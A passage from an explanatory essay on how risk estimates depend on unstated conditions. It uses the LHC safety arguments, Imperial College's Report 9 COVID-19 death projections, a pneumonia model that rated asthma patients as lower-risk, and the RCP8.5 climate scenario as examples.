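| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 10,001 | 100,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top two rows, making either input ten times larger makes the answer about ten times larger, while in the bottom row a flaw makes no difference to the chance of disaster. There is some evidence about how often scientific arguments fail, which makes the columns a reasonable range. There is hardly any evidence for choosing between the rows, which differ by a factor of ten million, so most of the uncertainty in the answer comes from the chance of disaster given a flaw.

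The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are huge. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%, a difference nobody would care about, and that an extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't justify making the correction either.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate doubts about the model from doubts about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues think this misses two ways of being wrong, a failure of the background theory and a plain mistake in the working. They split an argument into theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newton's law of gravity, the model is a description of the relevant bodies with their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculation turns the model into a probability. The chance that the whole argument holds is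 then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

They ask only for an "adequate" theory because Newton's law, though not exactly true, is good enough for many purposes.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was wrong. He used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to estimate an age of 20 to 40 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody at the time knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

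The model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers at Los Alamos understood the physics and predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another was written for metric ones.

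### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them.

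These figures only loosely support a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. The hospital and spreadsheet studies counted mistakes of all sizes, and most spreadsheet mistakes don't overturn the conclusion. Retractions are more relevant, since journals retract papers for serious faults, and counting them leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physics may be less error-prone than medicine.

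Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' safety argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times its final estimate of one in 500 million.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a flaw in this argument after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is biased evidence because, however often planets are destroyed, anyone alive to check will be on one that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence such as the date when the Earth formed, and arrived at an upper bound of one in a trillion per year on the probability of a catastrophe caused by accelerators.

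Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the repair contained "a fundamental error". If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, the Earth's formation date gives no information about that rate. A longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, whose acknowledgements credit Kent and others with spotting loopholes, needs the date only for the decay of empty space, where his objection is weaker. Kent also objected that the one-in-a-trillion figure assumes natural catastrophes are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those from accelerators. The factor is only ten under the RHIC reviewers' most cautious assumptions.

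Kent's 2003 paper, which was about other people's errors, itself overstated one of the RHIC bounds by a factor of two. The error changed nothing important, but it stood until 2015, when Kent corrected it after Johnson queried the figure.

### Doubt that lowers the estimate

One objection is that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for most estimates, but reply that a reported probability close to zero has almost no room to fall. In their example, the estimate would fall by a thousandth of its value if disaster were impossible whenever the argument was flawed, but would rise a millionfold if disaster were certain in that case.

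Their reply shows that the estimate has far more room to rise, but not that it should. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains that when an argument fails, readers go back to what they believed before hearing it. If an election model makes one candidate a near-certain winner and the model turns out to be broken, they go back to something like 50%. But someone who holds one ticket in a billion-ticket lottery started with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and doubts about his understanding of the lottery give him no reason to raise that estimate.

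A sensible person's beliefs about colliders before reading any safety report depend on how they view new physics. Someone who views it as a step into the unknown will choose one of the upper rows in the table, while someone who views it as one more experiment among thousands will choose one of the lower rows.

### The value of a second argument

Another objection is that no safety argument could pass this test, because any argument might be flawed. Some doubt would remain even about dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This answer is less helpful for colliders, because physicists and their critics disagree about how plausible the mechanisms for disaster are.

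Their better answer is that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. But as with backup systems in a reactor, the second argument helps much less if a single fault can defeat both arguments. Kent had warned about this in the RHIC case, where the evidence from the Moon and the stars depended on its own theoretical assumptions.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's paper for its three successive arguments. The first two are linked in a way that strengthens the safety case, because if black holes did not emit Hawking radiation, they would be more likely to keep their charge. The third, based on dense stars, relies mostly on well-tested physics at larger scales.

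The people involved were less independent than the arguments. Mangano also belonged to the five-member group that wrote the LHC safety review, and four of its members worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommend that outsiders repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment.

They apply the same doubt to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the estimate comes to 0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

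### The number nobody can supply

This leaves P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest term to estimate, partly because an argument can be wrong while its conclusion is right. Jaffe and colleagues noted, for example, that the assumptions that would undermine the evidence from the Moon and the stars would not make RHIC more likely to produce dangerous strangelets. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes serious faults in the RHIC papers but warns against inferring a high risk from them.

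The size of the term also depends on what A includes. If A is only the cosmic-ray argument, the theoretical reasons for safety would still hold if that argument failed, so P(X|not A) should be very small. If A covers everything physicists know about the question, a serious flaw is much less likely, but it would leave little other reason to think the collider safe. A reader who combines a high chance of failure from the first definition with a high chance of disaster given failure from the second will get a total that neither definition supports.

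In *Small Theories and Large Risks*, Ćirković (2012) asks whether to take improbable theories seriously when they predict a catastrophe with high probability. Even one such theory would set a lower bound for P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. In an invented example, if we guess that a flaw leaves a one in 10,000 chance that such a theory is true, and the theory makes disaster 90% likely, then P(X|not A) is at least 0.009%.

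Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risks*, proposes a "qualitative meta-analysis" for judges who have to rule on such experiments, which would not require them to settle on a figure.

### The verdict on the LHC

Ord and colleagues instead asked how small the missing term, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument, would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, the overall chance of disaster must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 0.15 in a million. If one in 10,000 arguments as good as the LHC's contains a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%.

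They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative, but they could find no plausible combination that met the limit without further justification. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final, and that people from outside physics should help estimate the missing terms.

That demand is fair, but it puts the whole burden of proof on one side. Ord and colleagues had no evidence that P(X|not A) was above 0.15%, and a physicist who views the collider much like the pencil would put it far lower. Their analysis shows that the report left something out, but not that the LHC was dangerous.

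On the Oxford Martin School's website, a one-sentence summary of Ord and colleagues' paper omits the paper's conditions and states that it "concludes that the risks involved in the LHC are larger than the official estimates". The LHC safety review had given no estimate of the probability, and the paper had offered only illustrative numbers and called for more work.

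## An epidemic projection and a hospital risk model

People who notice the danger of an epidemic or an illness usually act on it, and their actions change how many die, whereas a collision in the LHC turns out the same way whatever people believe about its safety. An estimate of deaths from an epidemic or illness therefore depends on an assumption about how people will respond. A well-known projection of COVID-19 deaths assumed that nobody would respond. A 1990s model of pneumonia deaths was based on patients whom doctors had already treated in the usual way. The COVID-19 figure was much higher than the number of deaths that followed, and the pneumonia figures would have been much too low for some patients if hospitals had acted on them.

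### How the Imperial College model worked

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London's COVID-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), its ninth report, usually called Report 9. The team adapted a computer simulation made for pandemic influenza planning. In the simulation, an artificial population lives in households and goes to schools and workplaces in patterns roughly based on census and commuting data. An infected person can pass on the virus at home, at school or work, or through chance contacts elsewhere, and each of these three settings accounts for about a third of infections.

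The speed of the epidemic depends mainly on R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The team set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They calculated deaths from infections using a fatality rate for each age group, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80. The average for Great Britain was 0.9%. In the simulation, infections enter each country from early January 2020, at a rate the team adjusted so that the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March.

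With no control measures and no change in behavior, the virus infects 81% of the population in this model, and daily deaths peak after about three months. The total is about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough check for Great Britain, with its 65 million people, gives

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000,

which is close to the figure from the full simulation.

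The team also ran the model with various measures in place. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic without stopping it, while *suppression* reduces the number of new infections per case to below one, so that the epidemic shrinks. These runs also depend on assumptions about how people respond. The team assumed, for example, that 70% of households would comply when a sick member had to isolate, and that half would comply with a two-week quarantine of the whole household.

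| Supposed response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation of the sick, household quarantine, distancing of people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine, distancing of everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing of everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000 to 53,000 |
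| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 |

All these figures use an R0 of 2.4, and the suppression figures cover two years. Their ranges reflect how early the government acts. In the lowest case, distancing begins whenever intensive care units report 60 new cases in a week, and in the highest it begins at 400. For the United States, the team projected 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths under mitigation and gave no totals for suppression. Differences in what people do alone account for the almost 60-fold gap in projected deaths between the first row and the best case in the last.

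### The two halves of the condition

Ferguson and colleagues stated at the start of the results that their projection assumed the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They had already described significant spontaneous changes in the introduction as highly likely even without government orders. They therefore thought the condition improbable, though they gave no probability for it, and their figure of 510,000 deaths was not an unconditional estimate.

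The death totals come a page after the condition, in a sentence that mentions only "an unmitigated epidemic". The tables label the same run "Do nothing", which most readers would take to mean that the government does nothing. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study left out its conditions, but Report 9's summary avoided this problem because it contains neither of the two large totals. Anyone who quoted those totals got them, directly or secondhand, from the body of the report, where the condition was close by.

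The figure is also based on the assumption that hospitals can treat everyone who needs care, which makes it too low. In the model, 4.4% of infected people need a hospital and 30% of those need critical care, which is 1.32% of all infections. Half of these critical care patients die, which accounts for 0.66 percentage points of the 0.9% average fatality rate. But the team projected that peak demand for critical care would be more than 30 times the supply. If everyone who needed a critical care bed had died for lack of one, the fatality rate would have been 1.56%, with about 880,000 deaths. So 510,000 was not a worst case, even though its main condition was pessimistic.

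### How the projection became a failed forecast

Newspapers in both countries soon reported the two totals as the number of deaths to expect if the virus spread unchecked. President Trump said several times that spring that 2.2 million Americans could have died if the country had done nothing. His wording keeps the assumption that the government would not act, but leaves unclear the assumption that people would not change their behavior on their own. A listener who credits the government with the difference between 2.2 million and the actual deaths is also crediting it with saving people who would have stayed at home anyway.

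On 25 March, two days after Britain went into lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the United Kingdom were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The next day Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, described this as an adjustment from 500,000, and commentators took the lower figure as an admission that the forecast had failed. Ferguson replied that his estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed. The new figure was lower because it was for a country with strict controls, and Report 9 had already put deaths under all four measures at 8,700 to 39,000.

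Report 9 estimated 510,000 deaths for a country without a lockdown, so the lower death toll under a lockdown cannot refute it. The same defence would apply to an estimate of five million, however. When a condition never comes true, critics can test the estimate only by examining its inputs, and several criticisms of Report 9 are valid on that basis.

The large totals came without a range. The team's tables show between 410,000 and 550,000 deaths as R0 goes from 2.0 to 2.6. The fatality rate matters more than R0. The team gave a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4% around its average of 0.9%. Because deaths rise in proportion to this rate, that interval alone means the total could be anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000.

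A more serious criticism is that the team never modelled the most likely alternative to a lockdown, in which the government orders nothing and frightened people keep apart voluntarily. Judging what the lockdown achieved requires that comparison. The tables give a rough idea of the result, because a fall in contacts has much the same effect in the model as a lower R0. If everyone in the model had cut their contacts by a sixth for the whole epidemic, R0 would have dropped from 2.4 to 2.0 and about 410,000 people would still have died. Small changes in habits would not have prevented a large number of deaths in Britain, but the report doesn't show how large the voluntary changes would have been.

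The suppression figures are easier to compare with events. By March 2022, Great Britain had officially counted more than 150,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The report's highest suppression figure, for an R0 of 2.6 and the weakest package of measures, is 120,000. This comparison is imperfect too, because the government did not follow any of the modelled policies exactly, more infectious variants appeared, and vaccines arrived within a year. Still, it does not support the view that the team exaggerated the danger.

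Critics also complained that the computer code was old and hard to check. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released *CovidSim Report 9*, a set of files that let others reproduce the report's tables. The release has a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns a study's code. This check confirms that the program produces the published numbers, but it doesn't test the assumptions behind them.

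### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Doctors would like to treat mild pneumonia at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable for the patient. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, tested whether computers could identify the patients who would be safe there. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight methods, from a standard statistical formula to a neural network, on 9,847 of the records to predict death from facts such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses, and tested them on the rest. Among the 30% of test patients each method rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

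One method in the project learned readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so, according to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died.

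Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more cautious. The project's doctors said that hospitals had *probably* treated asthma patients this way, and suggested as another possible reason that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account reports how much each factor contributed. A difference in age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the new model that the 2015 team fitted to the 14,199 records adjusted for age and many other facts, and asthma still appeared to lower the risk.

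An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. A hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. It sends most of those with asthma to intensive care and most of the others to an ordinary ward. The last row shows what would happen if the hospital sent everyone home, which it has never done.

| Treatment | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 36 of 900 die (4%) | 1 of 50 dies (2%) |
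| Ordinary ward | 14 of 100 die (14%) | 95 of 950 die (10%) |
| Usual care (both combined) | 50 of 1,000 die (5%) | 96 of 1,000 die (9.6%) |
| Home | 250 of 1,000 would die (25%) | 120 of 1,000 would die (12%) |

Patients with asthma are more likely to die than other patients under every treatment, yet under usual care they die about half as often, because nine in ten of them get the best treatment. By the law of total probability, their risk of death is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 5%. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly estimate the risk under usual care as 5% for asthma patients and 9.6% for the others. If the hospital then frees beds by sending the asthma patients home because their estimated risk is lower, it will expect 50 deaths among them and see 250. Sending the other group home would have caused 24 extra deaths instead of 200.

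The model's 5% is P(death | asthma and usual care), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma and sent home). Like the estimate for the reservoir, which the ministry fills only when the wall is sound, the 5% describes outcomes under existing decisions, not what would happen if someone decided differently. Testing the model on more records would not reveal the problem. The 4,352 test patients in the real study came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care, so a model could predict their deaths very well and still be dangerous to use when deciding whom to send home.

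### What the pneumonia researchers wrote down

Cooper and colleagues recognized the general problem. Near the end of the 1997 paper, they state that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, because their database covered only hospital patients. The ideal data would come from a trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but they considered this unethical because some very ill people would end up at home. They proposed instead to randomize the doctors, giving only some of them the computer's advice, and to compare how their patients fared.

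But the paper's abstract presents the accuracy figures as useful for choosing between hospital and home without mentioning the assumption, and asthma appears only in the lists of variables. The paper states the condition only in general terms and doesn't say for which patients it was likely to be false, which a doctor with an asthmatic patient would have needed to know.

The assumption matters even more in a later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The study used records that included people treated at home, and it predicted severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. Of 686 test patients, the best model would have sent 394 home, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors actually sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The team estimated that following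 the model would save the United States about $1.5 billion a year in hospital costs.

At least 114 of the 394 patients had been in the hospital, since doctors sent only 280 home. The 1.3% is right only if every one of those hospital patients would have done just as well at home. The paper states this assumption explicitly and argues that it is reasonable because the model recommends home only for patients at very low risk. But if hospital care had prevented a bad outcome in just six of the 114, the model's count would rise from five to 11, or 2.8%, which is worse than the doctors' rate.

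The project never used its neural network on patients, even though it was the most accurate model. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team knew how to correct the network for asthma but could not see what else it had learned, which might include a similar error about pregnant women, for example. They preferred the simpler statistical formula, in which they could find the number attached to asthma and change it. The 2015 model could also be inspected, and it showed the same suspicious pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

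Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the effect of asthma to zero or having experts redraw it as harmful. Either change is safer than leaving the effect alone, but the new value comes from medical judgment. It can't be read from the model, because the records contain no patients whom doctors sent home.

The original number needs correcting only for some users. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices needs to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they normally get, so the lower risk is correct for the insurer.

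### Prediction under interventions

In *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, July 2025), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide a treatment decision should estimate the patient's risk under each option the doctor is considering. They call this *prediction under interventions*. The pneumonia models instead estimated what the paper calls risk "under current care", and those estimates hold only while doctors keep treating patients as they did when the data were collected.

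Van Geloven and colleagues show how the simpler solutions researchers have tried can fail. The most obvious is to include treatment in the model as another fact about the patient, as a New Zealand model does with blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the drugs, the model estimates a 15% risk of heart disease or stroke within five years. If the user changes the entry to "no drugs", the estimate drops to 11%. The drugs probably don't cause this difference. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, which the model does not record, so the 11% describes the risk for healthier women rather than this woman's risk without the drugs.

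Another approach is to use data only from patients who had the treatment. A review of models for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body found 58 studies, all limited to people already on the machine. Eleven were explicitly meant to help doctors decide whom to put on it. But the patients doctors chose for the machine may differ from those they turned down, who are missing from the models' data.

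Ignoring treatment altogether gives risk under current care again. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins to prevent heart disease, estimates risk over ten years from data in which some people began taking statins during that time. Suppose it gives a patient a risk of 9%, that 40% of similar people in the data soon started statins, and that statins cut their risk by a quarter. If r is the risk without statins, then

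0.6 × r + 0.4 × 0.75 × r = 0.9 × r = 9%,

so r is 10%. These numbers are invented, but a doctor who prescribes statins from 10% upward would wrongly leave this patient untreated.

Warnings alone may not prevent such misreadings. A British study of COVID-19 deaths, based on the records of more than 17 million adults, seemed to show that smokers were less likely to die. Its model also adjusted for lung diseases, which smoking causes, and this hid part of the harm. The researchers warned against reading the result as an effect of smoking, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers at first read it that way, and that France nearly left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

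Their main recommendation is that authors define exactly what a prediction estimates before they build the model, and pass this definition on to the model's users. The table below applies the main points to the 1997 pneumonia study.

| What authors should state | The 1997 pneumonia study |
|---|---|
| Which patients the model is for | Those whom a doctor could reasonably treat in the hospital or at home, but the data cover only those in the hospital |
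| When doctors will use it | On deciding whether to admit the patient |
| The outcome and the period | Death in the hospital within 60 days |
| The facts it uses | The most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in the hospital, some of which come after the decision |
| The treatments it covers | Usual hospital care, with no separate figure for home |
| Who got which treatment, and why | Doctors decided, partly on the basis of how ill the patient seemed |
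| The assumptions needed | That low risk in the hospital means low risk at home |

Completing the fourth and fifth rows would have revealed the problem before any computation. When a patient arrives at the hospital, the doctor does not yet have two days of test results, and the model has no risk estimate for one of the two choices.

Estimating the risk under a treatment is harder than stating which treatment is assumed. If doctors assigned treatments by judgment, analysts have to assume that the data include every important reason for those choices that also affects survival, and they cannot confirm this from the data. Randomized trials avoid the problem, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. No statistical method could have estimated how the asthma patients would fare at home, because the database included no patients treated at home. Prediction under interventions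 would at least have required a statement that no estimate was available for home treatment.

Even a sound estimate can go out of date once people use it. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. Doctors who act on a model's predictions change the treatment that those predictions assumed. Report 9 had a similar effect on a national scale, because it helped persuade the British government to adopt the measures that the report had assumed would not be taken.

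### Ord's one in six

An author can also build the expected response into the estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. His estimate is unconditional because it already allows for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow.

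Ord writes that his estimate of one in six would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. With two bullets in six chambers, the risk is one in three. A campaigner who quotes one in six as the risk if nobody acts is therefore giving about half the risk that Ord's comparison implies. A skeptic who lowers the one in six because people are sure to respond is counting that response twice.

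## The RCP8.5 climate scenario

Ord's one-in-six estimate takes into account how he expected humanity to respond. Climate researchers usually instead describe one course that population, energy use and climate policy might take and work out what would follow, leaving open how likely that course is. The best known of these scenarios is RCP8.5, in which the world burns far more coal than today and warms by nearly 5°C by 2100. Its developers meant it as a high-emissions case, but hundreds of papers presented it as "business as usual", which many readers took to mean the future they should expect.

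### From emissions to damage

A published figure for climate damage usually comes from three models run one after another. An *integrated assessment model*, which links the economy, the energy system and land use, uses assumptions about population, technology and policy to project greenhouse gas emissions over time. A climate model uses those emissions to project temperatures, rainfall and sea levels. An impact model then estimates how these would affect harvests, health or buildings.

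In an invented example, a port city wants to know the chance that the sea will flood its center before 2100. Under a high-emissions scenario, a climate model gives a 75% chance that the world warms by more than 3°C. The city's engineers estimate a 75% chance of a flood if warming exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance if it doesn't.

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.60

The 60% is a projection rather than a prediction because it takes the scenario's emissions as given. It allows for doubt about how the climate will respond and how well the city's defenses will hold.

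The difference matters when somebody checks the figure later. If the world emits much less than the scenario assumed and the center stays dry, the 60% estimate may still have been right, just as the lockdown left Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths untested. Climate models are easier to test, because researchers can rerun them with actual emissions and compare the results with measured warming.

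### What RCP8.5 assumed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its fourth assessment in 2007. Climate modelers wanted new scenarios for the next one by 2010, which was too soon to write full new accounts of society and the economy. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, describes how researchers saved time by starting from *radiative forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences. They chose forcing levels of 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square meter for the year 2100 and took one published scenario for each. They called the results Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, because each stood for a larger group of published scenarios.

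A team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis developed the highest pathway. According to Riahi, Rao and colleagues (*RCP 8.5*, 2011), its main purpose was to serve as input to the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modeling groups around the world run the same experiments and compare the results.

The scenario describes a divided world of 12 billion people in 2100. Incomes grow slowly, to about $20,000 a person. Countries trade little energy or technology, and clean energy gets cheaper only slowly. The energy needed for each dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, half the average rate from 1940 to 2000. Energy demand nearly triples, coal use rises almost tenfold, and yearly greenhouse gas emissions reach three times their 2000 level. Governments adopt no climate policy, although they clean up other air pollution. Riahi and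 colleagues also stated that the scenario needs far more fossil fuel than the reserves that companies could extract at the time.

The RCPs' developers did not assign them probabilities, writing that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them. They chose an even number of pathways so that none would look like the obvious middle. Climate modelers needed inputs far enough apart to produce clearly different climates, and providing those inputs did not require knowing which was most likely.

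RCP8.5's developers reported that its forcing was around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. This percentile is only a count of scenarios. It doesn't mean that a world without climate policy has a 10% chance of higher forcing, because modelers don't draw their scenarios at random from the possible futures, and several teams may rely on the same doubtful assumption.

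### How it became "business as usual"

In their conclusions, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was at the high end of the scenarios without climate policy. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer, because other researchers kept "business as usual" and dropped "high-emission".

This mistake was easy to make because only one of the four pathways, RCP8.5, came from a model run without climate policy. Researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve would compare it with a lower pathway and attribute the whole difference to policy. The scientists who planned the RCPs had explicitly ruled out this comparison in 2010, since each pathway had its own assumptions about population and technology. Proper comparisons became possible in 2017, when a fuller set of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways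 (SSPs), came out about five years late.

"Business as usual" describes only one of RCP8.5's conditions, the absence of climate policy. The scenario also assumes fast population growth, slow technical progress and a return to coal. These extra conditions have a large effect on forcing. In the SSPs, a middle-of-the-road world without climate policy reaches about 6.5 W/m², and modelers could get only one of the five pathways to reach 8.5. The resulting scenario, SSP5-8.5, replaced RCP8.5 in CMIP6. It assumes a smaller population and much faster economic growth than RCP8.5, but a similar expansion of coal.

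### The dispute over coal

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) argued against using a vast expansion of coal as a business-as-usual assumption. Many baselines had the world burning several times its known recoverable coal reserves by 2100. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) traces this to a 1997 theory that mining companies learn as they dig and can eventually reach much more of the coal in the ground. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) explains that the estimates behind the scenarios included all the coal geologists had identified, not just the part that might be minable.

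The criticism also weakens the support for RCP8.5 from the literature. About 40 published scenarios had a similar forcing, but if they all based their coal assumptions on the same theory, they are closer to one judgment than to 40 independent ones.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 no longer deserved its prominence in research. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. called their paper "hugely significant" in *The politics of unlikely climate scenarios* (Pielke, 2017). The paper also warned that high baselines had influenced official figures such as the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from each extra ton of carbon dioxide, which governments use to weigh regulations. If so, the missing condition affected official estimates as well as newspaper headlines.

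Climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the argument to a wider audience in their January 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and estimated that the policies then in place would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100.

Some researchers thought the old description was accurate. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, calculated that the world's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, which were higher than in the scenario, while fossil-fuel emissions were falling below it. A match over 15 years is also weak evidence about 2100, because most of the disputed coal use comes later in the scenario.

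Using RCP8.5 is easier to defend without the label. Strong warming stands out more clearly from natural variation, so high-end runs help scientists detect how the climate is changing. They also allow comparisons with older studies. And the same amount of heating might result from lower emissions than the scenario assumes if thawing permafrost or other feedbacks release more greenhouse gas. When researchers ran climate models on RCP8.5's emissions instead of its fixed concentrations, the forcing averaged 8.75 watts per square meter, not 8.5. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the development of the RCPs, told Hausfather in 2019 that such forcing levels were "not implausible" and worth exploring, provided that authors made clear that the scenario was high-end.

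### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The developers of the RCPs followed an earlier practice of publishing scenarios without probabilities. In 2000, an IPCC team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who later helped write the RCP8.5 paper, published 40 emissions scenarios and described them all as equally sound. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its probability. He argued that if experts don't estimate the probability, users who know less will make their own estimates, so he preferred the subjective estimates of the people who had built the scenarios.

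Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but nobody can repeat the 21st century. Emissions depend on how societies, economies and technologies develop, and each development changes what can happen next. They feared that expert probabilities would hide this uncertainty behind numbers that looked more scientific than they were.

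The port city example illustrates Schneider's concern. Its 60% chance of a flood applies only under high emissions, so the engineers run two more scenarios. Under medium emissions, the chance of passing 3°C is 45%, which makes the chance of a flood 42%. Under low emissions, the world almost certainly stays below 3°C, and the chance of a flood is 15%.

The city now has a figure for each scenario but no overall figure, because that depends on the probability it assigns to each scenario.

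| Weight on high, medium and low emissions | Overall chance of a flood |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 45% |
| One third each | 39% |
| 5%, 55%, 40% | 32% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 15% |

Schneider was right that declining to publish weights doesn't stop people from using them. Someone who repeats the 60% as the city's risk is using the weights in the first row, probably without meaning to, and someone who averages the three figures is using those in the third.

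But good weights are hard to find. In 2019, Hausfather reported two estimates for RCP8.5. Energy experts in one survey gave it a 5% chance, while a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%. The two estimates measure different things. The 5% applies only among futures without climate policy, so it is another conditional estimate. If such futures had a 20% chance, and no future with climate policy produced emissions that high, RCP8.5 would have a 1% chance overall. A scenario is also a single path within a continuous range of futures, so any useful weight has to apply to a band around it.

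A government choosing its climate policy, like the minister with the dam, doesn't need to assign weights to the scenarios. The port city has almost no influence on global emissions and has to build a wall of some height, so it needs at least rough weights, or a decision about which scenarios the wall should withstand.

### Rating the cause and the effect

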